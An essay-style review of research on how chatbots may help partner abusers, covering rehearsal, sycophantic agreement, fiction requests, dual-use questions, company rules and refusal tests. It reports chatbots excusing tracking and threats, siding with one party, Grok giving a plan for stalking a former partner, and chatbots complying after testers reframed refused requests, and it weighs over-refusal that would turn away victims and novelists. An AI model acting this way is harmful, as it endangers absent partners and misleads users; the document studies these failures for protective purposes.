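No study appears to have followed people who rehearsed abuse with a chatbot to see what they later did to the person they had in mind. The obvious experiment would randomly assign some men to rehearse abusing their partners, and no ethics committee should allow it. Researchers could still get much of the answer by combining studies that put nobody at greater risk.

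Researchers could start by studying mild pressure instead of abuse. Volunteers would practise persuading a chatbot character to give up a free weekend and cover a work shift. The character would soon give in to some volunteers and keep refusing others. A third group would play the person being pressured, and a fourth would talk to the chatbot about something else. Each volunteer would then make the same request of an actor who had agreed to take part and could stop at any time. Raters who did not know which group the volunteer was in would count how often the volunteer kept pushing after a clear refusal. To test whether resemblance strengthens any effect, the researchers would model the character on the actor for half the volunteers. They would hold a second meeting a week later to test whether the effect lasts.

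Such an experiment could establish cause, but only for conduct far milder than Colin's. Researchers would also need to study men who have already abused a partner, but should randomly assign them only to activities meant to help. Some men in a perpetrator programme could have supervised practice in walking away from an argument, or in playing the victim's role, in addition to the usual sessions. The men's own accounts would not be enough to judge the result. In the study by Seinfeld and colleagues, the offenders scored so high on a scale for presenting oneself favourably that the researchers disregarded their answers about empathy. Support workers who could help partners and former partners stay safe would have to ask for their accounts separately, and only if they wished to take part.

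Researchers would have to observe rehearsal itself where it already happens. Men in these programmes could volunteer their past and current chat logs, and researchers could compare each man with himself over several months. If he was more abusive in the weeks after he rehearsed than in other weeks, his upbringing and temperament could not explain the difference, because they would not have changed. A court hearing or an ex-partner's new boyfriend might still provoke both the rehearsal and the abuse, so researchers would need to record such events. They would also need to separate rehearsals from fantasies about invented people, to see whether only the rehearsals came before abuse.

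Staff would have to act if they found a serious threat in a log, and they would have to tell the men this at the start. Some of the most dangerous men would then refuse to join. Chatbot companies could reach more of them by testing, on a random share of users, a safeguard such as a prompt that interrupts role-played threats against a real former partner. The test would show whether the prompt ended the scene, but researchers would again need to hear from the former partners to learn whether it protected anyone.

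If the effect of rehearsing abuse were as small as the correlation for violent games, a study would need around 2,250 people for an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with the 39 in the study by Seinfeld and colleagues.

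## How a chatbot's agreement affects a grievance against a partner

Colin may never rehearse anything and may only complain about Ruth to a chatbot that tells him he is right. Most of what Brett Dadig described getting from ChatGPT was this kind of validation. Validation is easier to study than rehearsal, because researchers can safely have volunteers discuss a minor quarrel with an agreeable chatbot. Such experiments show that a chatbot's stance affects how people judge a dispute, but none of those described here set out to recruit abusers.

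### From complaint to verdict

A chatbot that receives Colin's complaint has only his side of it, in his words, and people who control a partner usually describe it in kinder terms. He can present forty phone calls in a day as care, because he was worried, or as a response to being hurt, because she left without explaining. He may believe either account. Casting oneself as the injured party sways people too. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which observers who saw this reversal found the victim less believable and more to blame, and the perpetrator less abusive.

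Training makes a chatbot more likely to accept a user's account of a grievance against his partner, because companies tune their models using human ratings, which often favour agreement. *Sweet Talkers* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2026) summarises research by Mrinank Sharma and others, who found that human raters and models trained on such ratings frequently preferred replies that agreed with a user's mistake to replies that corrected it.

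The reply then restates Colin's own account in calm, fluent prose. It reads like the view of an outsider with no stake in the quarrel, though its only source is Colin. He can reread it before he rings again, or show it to Ruth, much as the driver in the recorded car journey made her wife listen to ChatGPT. The "performance reviews" of partners also make a grievance look like an impartial judgement.

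### One complaint, two replies

Suppose Ruth has asked Colin to stop ringing her. He types: "Six years together and now she won't pick up. I only ring because I'm worried about her. Doesn't she owe me a conversation?"

An agreeable chatbot might answer: "After six years, of course you want answers. You're ringing because you care, and it's unfair of Ruth to shut you out." A more careful one might answer: "It hurts to be cut off after six years. Has Ruth told you whether she wants to hear from you? How often have you been ringing?"

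Both replies begin with sympathy. In the agreeable one, the chatbot then affirms that the calls are a form of care and that Ruth is treating Colin badly, though his message cannot establish either claim. He could send her a screenshot of that reply. In the careful one, the chatbot endorses neither claim, so he has nothing to send. It asks for the two facts he left out, which distinguish a worried phone call from harassment. If he answers honestly, the chatbot can tell him plainly to stop in its next reply.

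The questions would do little to stop a determined man, who may not answer honestly and can start a new chat. But a man who is still undecided would have to type out that she told him to stop.

### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

The most direct evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026). The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or proposed to do. On ordinary requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The models also sided with 51% of people whom readers of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, and endorsed 47% of statements about harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature. The headline figure is that models affirm users 49% more often than people do. It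 appears to be an average of these three results, so it probably means percentage points.

For the advice questions and the harmful acts, Cheng and colleagues counted only replies that clearly took a position. In the advice set, that left a median of 885 out of 3,027 replies per model. The models are also old now. According to the preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the tests ran between March and August 2025, and the models included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

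Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States tested the effect of agreement. In two of them, people imagined being the person Reddit readers had judged to be wrong in a dispute, and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

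After the live chats, people who had talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The differences were larger in the imagined disputes, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to repair things. Cheng and colleagues also found that half of the participants who had read agreement apologised or admitted fault in messages to the other person, compared with three-quarters of those who had read disapproval.

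Users' existing beliefs cannot explain these differences, because the researchers assigned people to the two versions at random, so the groups should have started with similar beliefs. But there was no neutral group, so some or all of the difference could have come from disapproval making people contrite rather than agreement making them stubborn. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as approval, which is also a risk with the careful reply to Colin.

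The objection has more force for people who are already certain. The researchers chose ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, in which people had room to change their minds. A man who has no doubt that his wife deserves to be watched has little room to become surer, so the experiments are weaker evidence about him than about a man who is wondering whether he has gone too far. They also measured what people intended to do immediately after reading a reply, not what they did later.

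Agreement had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, and participants often called the agreeable chatbot "fair" or "honest". People trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. A warm tone made no difference to their judgements. The agreeable replies also mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain their effect.

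People rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the live experiment they rated their likelihood of using the chatbot again 13% higher. Someone like Colin may therefore keep returning to an agreeable chatbot, though the experiments did not test repeated use.

### Excuses for abusing a partner

The disputes in these experiments were mild, but Lyu and colleagues asked chatbots to justify plainly abusive conduct. They built 320 scenarios by combining five kinds of relationship, four kinds of digital abuse, four histories of consent and four levels of resistance from the woman. The kinds of abuse were sharing intimate images, tracking, repeated sexual messages and threats. Her resistance ranged from going quiet to blocking the man, reporting him or consulting a lawyer. They worded each scenario five ways, so each chatbot received 1,600 requests.

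A reply counted as a failure if it contained a usable justification, even with a warning. Software trained on a small set of 240 hand-coded replies did most of the scoring, but two people separately checked all 196 failures by the two stricter chatbots and agreed on every one.

ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91.1% of the requests and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 96.6%. In Lyu and colleagues' counts, the two models' failures were concentrated among requests about current partners.

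| Who the woman was | ChatGPT 5.2 wrote the justification | Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Wife or live-in partner | 15.3% | 9.4% |
| Long-term partner | 19.1% | 4.1% |
| Former partner | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Someone he was dating or pursuing | 4.4% | 0.9% |
| Stranger | 3.4% | 0.3% |

Lyu and colleagues call this pattern the "Domestic Unprotected Zone" and compare it to the law's long reluctance to treat violence at home as a public matter. The comparison fits current partners but not former ones, since ChatGPT wrote a justification for abusing an ex slightly less often than for abusing a stranger. On this evidence, Colin would have met more resistance than a man whose wife still lived with him.

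ChatGPT's responses also varied with how the woman had resisted. It wrote the justification for 20.5% of requests in which she had only gone quiet and for 2.3% of those in which she had clearly said no. The share rose to 9% when she had blocked him, reported him or seen a lawyer. Nearly all of those failures concerned a wife or long-term partner. Lyu and colleagues call the overall change a partial reduction, but the rise at the end is more troubling because a woman at that stage is actively trying to protect herself.

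Tracking accounted for 37 of Claude's 54 failures. Most of its failures included a warning. Typically the reply called the behaviour wrong, then discussed openness and care between couples, and ended by justifying the behaviour. In these cases Claude itself described control as care, so the man did not have to.

Lyu and colleagues also tried two remedies. When they put a short preamble about the European Union's directive on violence against women before each request, all six chatbots refused almost everything, including the four that normally refused almost nothing. Criticising a reply afterwards did much less. The chatbots always conceded the point within the same conversation, but when the researchers repeated the 196 requests in new conversations a week later, the two stricter chatbots wrote the justification again in 194 of them. A user's complaint does not change the model, so it would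 not protect the next user's partner.

These requests asked openly for an excuse, which most people with a grievance presumably do not do. The study measured whether chatbots would supply excuses, not whether anyone believed or used them.

### Control presented as care or injury

Chang and colleagues tested a request that is closer to ordinary conversation, though it comes from the victim. The user asks for a letter apologising to her boyfriend, who wants to track her location. They varied the reason she gives for his demand: he loves her, he is jealous, he wants to keep her safe, or an earlier girlfriend cheated on him. In half the versions, he is also so upset that he cannot eat or sleep. The researchers sent all eight versions to seven models in nine languages, repeating each combination seven times, and collected 3,528 replies.

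The study recorded whether the model wrote a letter giving in to the boyfriend, and separately scored recognition from 0 to 3, with one point each for calling his conduct control, telling the woman she was not at fault, and treating the decision as hers. Two language models did the first round of coding, and native speakers with experience of gender-based violence checked 542 replies. The human and automated codes agreed closely on the letters but only moderately on self-blame.

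The table covers five models: Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Mistral Medium 3.5, Qwen 3.6 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. It leaves out the other two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, because they never wrote the letter.

| Language | Declined to write the letter | Average recognition score |
|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 76% | 2.18 |
| English | 70% | 1.96 |
| Catalan | 61% | 2.34 |
| Russian | 55% | 2.31 |
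| French | 52% | 2.30 |
| Arabic | 50% | 1.75 |
| Spanish | 47% | 2.21 |
| Hindi | 36% | 1.80 |
| Chinese | 20% | 1.76 |

Catalan did better than Spanish, and Chinese, one of the languages with the most training text, came last, so a shortage of training text does not explain the order. Attitudes in the text that models learn from may explain some of it, since Arabic, Hindi and Chinese had the lowest recognition scores. But Hebrew and Arabic, which Chang and colleagues had paired as related languages from one region, differed widely. Much depended on the model. DeepSeek declined 84% of the time in English and 2% in Chinese, and Mistral, a French company's model, declined 13% of the time in French.

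The five models declined 45% of the time when the boyfriend spoke only of love, 52% when he was jealous and 67% when he wanted to keep her safe. They declined no more often when he had been cheated on before than when he spoke only of love. The models seem to have treated a wish to protect her as a warning sign, but not a claim of past injury. Colin, who sees himself as the wronged party, would be claiming injury, though the test does not show how the models would have answered the boyfriend himself.

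The models declined more often when he was not eating or sleeping, 56% of the time compared with 48%, which is the opposite of what simple sycophancy predicts. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, found that emotional pressure and requests for validation often made models more sycophantic. The results may differ because the user in Chang and colleagues' test was describing someone else's distress, while Colin would be describing his own.

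The five models often helped with control even when they recognised it. Of the letters they wrote, 83% came in replies that earned at least one point for recognition. The woman would have read the whole reply, but her boyfriend would have seen only the letter.

### Whether newer models still take the user's side

A chatbot can stop praising its users and still take their side. Chatbots already flatter people less than they did. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, cite an audit in which ChatGPT's average score for overt praise fell from 1.66 with GPT-4o to 0.78 with GPT-5.

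Klem and Peters gave ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash the same Reddit quarrels twice, once as told by each party, and counted how often each model told both parties they were not at fault. DeepSeek did so in 43% of cases in its consumer app and in 82.3% through the API, the interface that software developers use. The other three did so more often in their apps than through their APIs, ChatGPT by 24 percentage points. Lyu and colleagues and Chang and colleagues both used APIs, so their figures may not match what people see in the apps.

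The apps' average share of sycophantic replies across four measures ranged from 57.4% for Gemini to 81.6% for ChatGPT. These averages overstate the problem because they include softened criticism and validated feelings, which may just be tact, although tact does not require a model to tell both people in a quarrel that they are right.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) drew on a sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026, in which about 38,000 people had asked for personal guidance. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of the ones about relationships. Claude sometimes agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong. It also helped some users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness at their request, which could be dangerous if the user is fixated on someone.

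Across all topics, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back, and in 9% of those without pushback. People pushed back most often when asking about relationships. Anthropic therefore wrote artificial relationship scenarios in which users criticised Claude's first answer or gave a lot of one-sided detail. Claude produced two replies to each scenario, and a second copy of Claude graded them. Anthropic then gave the new model, Opus 4.7, real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. In relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6.

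This is encouraging, particularly since the test started from conversations that had already gone wrong. But Anthropic tested its own product, used Claude as the grader, and acknowledges that other changes to the model could have produced the improvement. It also does not know what users did after the conversations.

Choi and colleagues found less encouraging results for two other models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They turned 300 relationship worries into 2,400 prompts and followed each reply with "Are you sure?" Human raters judged that GPT-5 Mini challenged the user in 17% to 31% of first replies, depending on the wording of the worry, and in 12% to 25% of second replies. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 28% to 38% of replies both times. Whether the user asked a question or gave an order made no consistent difference, but the view the user implied had more effect. Many prompts were about hurt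 or jealousy, not wrongdoing, so a reply that didn't challenge the user was not always a bad one.

Newer models therefore only partly solve the problem. The best of them resist some requests every time, and training can reduce sycophancy in relationship advice, but several models from 2026 still readily sided with the user. The successors to all these models may behave differently.

### Victims also tell one side

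A chatbot that challenged every complaint would fail Ruth. If she writes that Colin rings forty times a day and the chatbot asks her to consider how worried he must be, it repeats his own excuse. She may be used to people doubting her, and she can offer a chatbot no more proof than he can.

Two of the standards for good replies can conflict here. Anthropic counts it as a fault if Claude agrees, based on one person's account, that their partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. Chang and colleagues give a reply the point for naming control only if it does so without hedging.

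Withholding agreement conflicts less with believing victims than it may seem to, because victims do not always complain about their partners. The woman in Chang and colleagues' test blames herself, so agreeing with her would have helped her boyfriend. Two models never wrote the letter she asked for. Claude Haiku 4.5 earned all three points for recognition in each of its 504 replies, and GPT-5.5 averaged 2.67. Both models could refuse a victim's request without doubting her account.

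Making chatbots colder would be a poor way to make them less sycophantic. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), using ratings by 877 people, consistently links sycophancy with empathy, which a frightened person may need before she will say more. A colder tone might not help with Colin either, because the agreeable replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiment were just as influential when they sounded like a machine.

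A chatbot may do better to judge the conduct the user describes rather than the absent person's character. Demanding a partner's location as proof of love is controlling, whoever does it, and a chatbot can say so to either partner. It can also ask each of them what happens when one says no, and whether either is afraid. Ruth's answers would help her recognise what Colin is doing, and an honest answer from Colin would give the chatbot grounds to challenge him.

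This approach still depends on a truthful account. Colin could write that Ruth is the one who checks his phone and decides whom he may see. A chatbot that treated his account as true would tell him that Ruth was abusing him, and he could forward the reply to her. Neither Anthropic nor Chang and colleagues report testing a case in which an abuser presents himself as the victim of control.

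## Where fiction ends and help with abuse begins

Suppose Colin asks a chatbot for a short story in which a man writes to his former partner's employer, hinting that she is unstable. The letter is part of the story, so the chatbot writes it. Colin could then change the names and send the letter to the employer of his own former partner, Ruth. A novelist who made the same request would get the same letter and put it in a book. Companies have to decide what their chatbots should write in such cases, and a rule strict enough to stop Colin would also stop some novelists and victims.

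### The case for dark fiction

Fiction about abuse has value, some of it practical. In Patrick Hamilton's 1938 play *Gas Light*, a husband makes his wife doubt her own mind. The word "gaslighting" comes from the play, and many victims now use it to explain what a partner did to them. A chatbot that refused to write a cruel husband could not help anyone write a play like this.

A story about stalking can frighten its readers without teaching them anything they could use, because the novelist can leave out how the stalker found an address. This is harder with coercive control, because a convincing portrait of a manipulative husband consists largely of his techniques.

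A second argument is that adults should be free to read and write what they like, even things others find repellent. OpenAI took roughly this view in early 2025, when it announced a revised Model Spec and promised users freedom to "explore, debate, and create with AI without arbitrary restrictions", with guardrails against real harm. This freedom covers whatever a man imagines, but not harming Ruth, who has agreed to nothing, so people who accept the principle can still disagree about which stories harm her.

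Survivors write about abuse too, and they often need to include the abuser's worst lines. A chatbot that refuses to write them treats a woman's own life as unsuitable material, perhaps after years in which a partner decided what she could say. But a chatbot cannot check who is a survivor, and an abuser may believe that he is one.

The last argument is that crude restrictions don't work. A filter for words such as "rape" or "stalking" would block a survivor's account of her marriage and let through Colin's letter to the employer, which could be written without violent words. This is a strong argument against word filters, but it does not rule out better restrictions, because chatbots respond to the meaning of a whole request.

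### The case against an exemption for fiction

The opposing argument is that a fictional frame should make no difference to what a chatbot provides:

1. A letter, message or plan works just as well outside a story as inside it.
2. A chatbot cannot tell whether the user will take it out of the story.
3. Writers rarely need a version that would work.
4. A chatbot should therefore judge what its words would do in life and ignore the frame.

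The first premise is hard to dispute for scripting and planning, but it does not cover rehearsal. The scene at the sister's door may contain nothing that Colin couldn't have written himself. He gets practice from it, so a chatbot could remove every usable detail and still help him rehearse.

The second premise is true of nearly every request, including one for a polite email, so it can justify a refusal only if the text could do serious harm. The third premise is weak for writers whose subject is manipulation, and it does not apply to victims, who need information that works.

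If a chatbot would refuse to write something for use on a real person, putting it in a story is not a reason to write it. But a request for a dark story is not evidence of bad intent.

### Four criteria, applied to three people

A chatbot, or a company writing rules for one, could ask four things about the text that a user wants:

- Does it concern an identifiable target?
- Would its detail work in life?
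- Does the user's own situation appear in it?
- Does the user mean to send it to someone or act on it?

The marks of rehearsal help a reader work out what the user is doing. These criteria overlap with them, but are meant to help decide what the chatbot should write. The criteria are untested, and the table shows that simply counting them would give bad results.

| | Novelist writing about a stalker | Man who puts his former partner in a story under her real name | Victim who asks how stalkers find people |
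|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable target | No | Yes | Only the user herself |
| Detail that would work | Seldom necessary | Depends on the story | Yes, or the answer is useless |
| User's own situation | Perhaps, in disguise | Yes | Yes |
| Meant for use | To publish | Unknown | Yes, to protect herself |

The novelist is the easiest case. Her narrator can be frightening, plausible and even likeable, and the chatbot can write his thoughts as he waits outside a woman's flat. Only the second criterion is likely to cause trouble. If she asks how he got the address, the chatbot can begin the chapter when he already has it. The chapter loses some realism, which a writer proud of her research may resent, but few readers would notice.

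The man could be Colin, whose story meets the first and third criteria as soon as he names Ruth and describes the break-up. Many people use a former partner's real name when they write about a relationship they are trying to get over. Ruth might write such a story about Colin, and it would meet the same two criteria. A real name and a real break-up therefore cannot justify a refusal by themselves, but they are good reasons to look closely at the story's detail and intended use.

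If Colin wants to describe how quiet the house is without her, the chatbot can help him. If he wants the story to follow Ruth from her real workplace to her sister's street on the evening when she is alone, those details would also help him stalk her, and the chatbot should leave them out. If he asks for a version to post where her colleagues will read it, he has told the chatbot that he means to use it against her. Courts have also distinguished violent fantasy from crime, but they can consider evidence from outside the chat, while a chatbot has only what Colin has typed.

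The chatbot could also suggest that Colin change Ruth's name. This would be easy for him and would protect her from humiliation if the story got out. It would not stop a rehearsal, because Colin would still know who the character was, and a persona built from Ruth's messages would sound like her under any name.

The victim is asking for detail that works in her own situation, and she intends to act on it. A chatbot that added up the criteria would be more likely to refuse her than to refuse Colin. The criteria fail here because they were made for texts about somebody else, and she is asking about dangers to herself. However, a stalker could send exactly the same question.

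### Requests that a victim and an abuser could both make

A dual-use request is a question that a victim and an abuser could ask in the same words. Ruth might ask how stalkers find people because she has just moved to her sister's, and Colin might ask because he wants to find her. A user's claim to be a victim does not settle the matter, since anyone can claim that. A user who makes no such claim may still be a victim, since many victims do not think of themselves that way.

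A chatbot that cannot tell who is asking can still consider everyone who might send the same question. Anthropic recommends a version of this exercise in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. Suppose a share *p* of these people mean harm, and an answer lets each of them do extra harm *h* but gives each of the others a benefit *b*. Answering does more good than harm if (1 − *p*) × *b* is greater than *p* × *h*. If one person in 20 means harm, refusing is better only if *h* is more than 19 times *b*.

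Nobody knows *p* for questions like these, but the chatbot can choose an answer that changes *h* and *b*. Ruth would benefit a lot from a list of her own accounts and devices to check. The list adds little to what an abusive partner can do, since most of the abusers in the research by Freed and colleagues needed no instruction. A named woman's current address would help Colin a great deal, and most victims don't need anyone else's address.

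The amount of detail matters too, although people can disagree about how much is too much. In February 2026 ChatGPT gave one of McGlynn's colleagues a seven-point outline of how people groom children. McGlynn and colleagues call it "cursory" and, a few lines later, "detailed guidance" that could help abusers. Parents and teachers need to know in outline how groomers work, and child protection charities publish such outlines for them. Outlines and advice become more dangerous when the chatbot adapts them to a particular child or former partner.

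Software raises the same difficulty because it may be legitimate or abusive depending on who agreed to its use. Prakash and colleagues found that models often treated an app's presence in an app store as proof that it was legitimate.

### How good the answers to victims are

When a chatbot refuses to answer a victim, she loses whatever help the answer would have given her. The best evidence on how useful such answers are comes from a study by Prakash and colleagues, who collected questions about technology-facilitated abuse from published research, Reddit and Quora. Experts judged 268 answers for accuracy, completeness and safety, checking them against sources such as charities that support victims. GPT-4o answered 139 of the victims' questions. Claude 3.7 and two chatbots made for victims of partner violence, Ruth and Aimee, answered 43 each.

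Most of the answers had a flaw. The share is 81% in the paper's introduction, as quoted earlier, but 86% in its results. The experts rated 54% of GPT-4o's answers and 74% of Aimee's unsafe, and the two specialised chatbots did no better overall than the general ones. Most of the safety problems were missing warnings. In 88 cases the answer did not say that a victim who is gathering evidence should avoid alerting the abuser, and in 80 it did not say that he might become more dangerous if she changed something. Some advice did not fit the problem. For example, a chatbot told people who were being harassed on social media to change their passwords.

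The researchers also asked 114 people who had experienced such abuse to rate answers from the four chatbots. Participants had the most confidence in Aimee and found it the easiest to follow, although the experts had rated it unsafe most often. They rated the answers that experts considered perfect no higher than the flawed ones, but the comparison included only 22 perfect answers. A victim may therefore be unable to tell that an answer is dangerous.

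Some participants did see the danger of making an abuser worse, and they raised it 72 times in their comments. One pointed out that it would be hard to get her own phone plan while her spouse paid the bills, and that he might demand to know why she wanted one.

These results weaken the case for answering every victim's question, since a confident but unsafe answer can be worse than none. But they are not a good argument for refusal, because the alternatives are poor. Prakash and colleagues knew of only three clinics in the United States that help victims with technology, and they cite research showing that search engines and forums often give incomplete or unsafe advice too.

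Newer models may do better. But the researchers had told GPT-4o and Claude to put the victim's safety first. A frightened person may not think to do that, so she could get a worse answer from the same models.

### What the companies' rules say

OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, while Anthropic has a constitution for Claude and a separate usage policy for customers. McGlynn and colleagues examined the public documents of OpenAI, xAI and Character.AI for their March 2026 report. The table gives the rules as of the dates shown, and the companies may have changed them since.

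| Company | Fiction | Real people, harassment and stalking |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Extreme gore and similar material only where the context, such as creative writing, makes it appropriate (Model Spec, 2025 versions) | No "gratuitous abuse, harassment, or negativity toward individuals", unless someone explicitly asks for it and no other principle forbids it (March 2026) |
| Anthropic | Claude should weigh the value of creative work against the chance that someone will use the information to do harm (constitution, January 2026) | Customers may not use Claude to harass or intimidate people (usage policy, September 2025) |
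| xAI | No specific rule in the documents that McGlynn and colleagues describe (March 2026) | Bans stalking, harassment and publishing private information, but tells Grok to "assume good intent" and refuse certain requests only if there is "clear intent" (March 2026) |
| Character.AI | No public rule on what its characters may do in an abusive roleplay (March 2026) | Bans sexual harassment, grooming and sexual extortion (March 2026) |

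Anthropic's rule on fiction is closest to the second criterion, because it requires the model to consider how the information could be used outside the story. The model judges the balance, so nobody can tell from the rule alone how much detail a novelist will get.

OpenAI's exception for explicit requests applies only "in a context that does not violate other principles", which leaves open whether a roleplay about a real former partner violates one. McGlynn and colleagues also object that the Model Spec ranks harassment below child safety. No instruction can override its rules on child safety, but a developer or user can sometimes override those on harassment. A chatbot needs some flexibility to write a villain's dialogue, but that flexibility is harder to defend when the victim is a real, identifiable person.

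xAI's test of "clear intent" would serve the novelist and the victim well, because neither has any. It would also serve Colin. A man who wants to frighten a former partner has no reason to announce it, and his letter to her employer might look like an expression of concern. McGlynn and colleagues argue that the test is ill-suited to abuse for this reason. It resolves doubtful cases in favour of the user, while the risk falls on someone outside the conversation.

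Character.AI's rules mainly restrict users, but in a roleplay the chatbot writes part of the abuse. A ban on harassment by users does not establish when a character should stop. McGlynn and colleagues found that the platform offered scenes of rape and incest, and they write that terms of service "are works of fiction when it comes to VAWG" (violence against women and girls).

It isn't clear who will enforce Character.AI's rules. The company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported. It said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026) that a buyer had won the platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running.

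The way companies divide up the work may also leave gaps. Harassment, adult content and child safety often belong to different teams, and abuse of a partner can involve several of them. One technology company employee told McGlynn and colleagues that whoever is responsible for an issue that spans teams typically has to argue against four specialists, each committed to their own subject. A story that sexually humiliates a real woman and names her workplace could fall to three teams, and each might assume that another has dealt with it.

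### What chatbots did in tests

Several groups have tested whether chatbots would help with abuse. Only one test gives refusal rates for abuse directed mainly at partners, and its prompts were requests for excuses, not plans.

| Test | Chatbots | What testers asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues, December 2025 | Six, with 1,600 requests each | Messages justifying digital abuse | Refused: Mistral Small 0%, DeepSeek Chat 0.2%, Qwen 3 Next 0.4%, Gemini 3 Flash 0.9%, ChatGPT 5.2 91.1%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 96.6% |
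| Prakash and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Ruth and Aimee | Answers to questions that an abuser seemed to have written | All four gave some help; Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds |
| Reporters' tests described by McGlynn and colleagues | Grok | Help with stalking a former partner, a classmate or a celebrity | Gave detailed plans; no refusal rate |
| Refuge | Not named | Help with stalking and with anonymous harassment | Gave advice, though some chatbots refused direct requests; no refusal rate |
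| UNESCO, 2023 | One chatbot | Messages to harass a woman | Refused at first, then complied |

The refusal rates in the first row differ greatly between products. If one chatbot refuses a man's request, he can try another, so Lyu and colleagues argue that the most permissive popular chatbot sets the level of protection for everyone.

Counting an excuse with a warning as a refusal would have lowered Claude's failure rate from 3.4% to 0.7%. The stricter count is right for anything a man can copy, because he can send the message without the warning.

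ChatGPT seldom wrote an excuse for sharing a woman's intimate images, even if she was the man's wife or girlfriend. It much more often excused tracking, repeated sexual messages and threats within a couple. Models can evidently learn to recognise one kind of abuse by a partner as abuse, which suggests they could learn to recognise the others.

A company needs to know how often a chatbot refuses harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Lyu and colleagues sent no harmless requests, so a chatbot that refused every mention of abuse would have scored 100%. The same problem affects their most successful remedy, the preamble about European law. They suggest it worked by making the models treat the request as dangerous rather than as storytelling. Before adding such a preamble to every conversation, a company would need to know how many novelists and survivors the chatbot would turn away as a result.

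The study by Prakash and colleagues is more useful here because it included questions from victims and questions that looked as if they came from abusers. The chatbots attempted every question from a victim, but Ruth and Aimee also answered two-thirds of those that seemed to come from abusers. That is alarming in products made for victims, one of which the National Domestic Violence Hotline in the United States recommends. But two-thirds seems to mean four answers out of six, since the experts assessed only 49 of each chatbot's answers and 43 of those were to victims. The questions attributed to abusers were real posts whose wording suggested that the writer wanted to monitor a partner, though a few of the writers may have had other reasons.

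In October 2026 the technology site Digital Trends published *AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts that could help stalkers* (Mehrotra, 2026), which seems to be about the same study, since it lists the same unusual group of chatbots. If so, the headline is misleading. The researchers used one set-up for every question, designed to get good help for victims, and were not trying to manipulate the chatbots. The result therefore does not show how GPT-4o or Claude would have answered an abuser who asked without that set-up.

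Grok's replies were the most specific. When reporters asked about a celebrity, it used fans' posts to suggest where the person might be staying and when they might be out. It also gave a plan for stalking a former partner and described it as what 90% of obsessive exes do, which makes stalking seem normal. McGlynn and colleagues report no refusals in these tests, but they do not give the number of attempts.

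Refuge's account is also hard to weigh. Emma Pickering told McGlynn and colleagues that the chatbots answered the testers and offered unrequested ideas for avoiding detection, but she did not name the products or say how often this happened. Refuge knows better than most testers what an abuser would find useful, so its findings are good evidence that such help was available, though not of how common it was.

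In the UNESCO test, the chatbot eventually supplied insults aimed at a named woman and explained how to send such messages automatically. CARE's *AI Chatbots can help abusers harass women, warns Refuge* quotes Pickering as saying that chatbots "can work 24/7", which suggests that automated harassment could continue while the abuser sleeps. In both the UNESCO and Refuge tests, chatbots that had refused a request sometimes complied after the testers reframed it. The UNESCO test took place in 2023, on a much earlier generation of models.

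The gap between products extends beyond partner abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, asked chatbots about planning violent attacks such as school shootings. According to ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, Perplexity gave help in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged the user in 76%. Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases. A school shooting is easier to recognise as harmful than a letter to an employer, so a chatbot that helps plan a shooting is unlikely to refuse to write the letter.

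### Responses short of refusal

A chatbot can often give victims and writers most of what they need while leaving out what an abuser wants. When a question has both harmless and abusive uses, it can begin with general information. For example, if someone asks how stalkers find people, the chatbot can explain which of the user's own accounts, devices and contacts might reveal where they are, and how to check each one safely. It doesn't have to explain how to exploit them or look anybody up.

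Safety planning goes further, because the chatbot first finds out what could go wrong. NYU's *AI advice in the real world*, by the team that studied answers to victims, suggests that a model should consider who controls the device or account, and whether a change could provoke retaliation or destroy evidence. If Colin still pays for Ruth's phone, he may notice anything she changes on it. She may need to save his messages and speak to a support worker before she touches the settings. People who support victims asked for similar warnings in *Responsibly Assisting Technology-Facilitated Abuse Survivor Support Ecosystem Stakeholders with Generative AI*, by Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues. One wanted the chatbot to say, "When you make a change here, this might alert the other person."

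Such an answer should be short. One participant in the study by Prakash and colleagues called a 692-word reply overwhelming, and such comments came up 71 times. The chatbot could give the safest next step first and offer the rest afterwards. It should also choose a referral that suits the person. Ruth might need Refuge, while Colin would be better off with a service like the Respect Phoneline, a British helpline for people worried about their own abusive behaviour.

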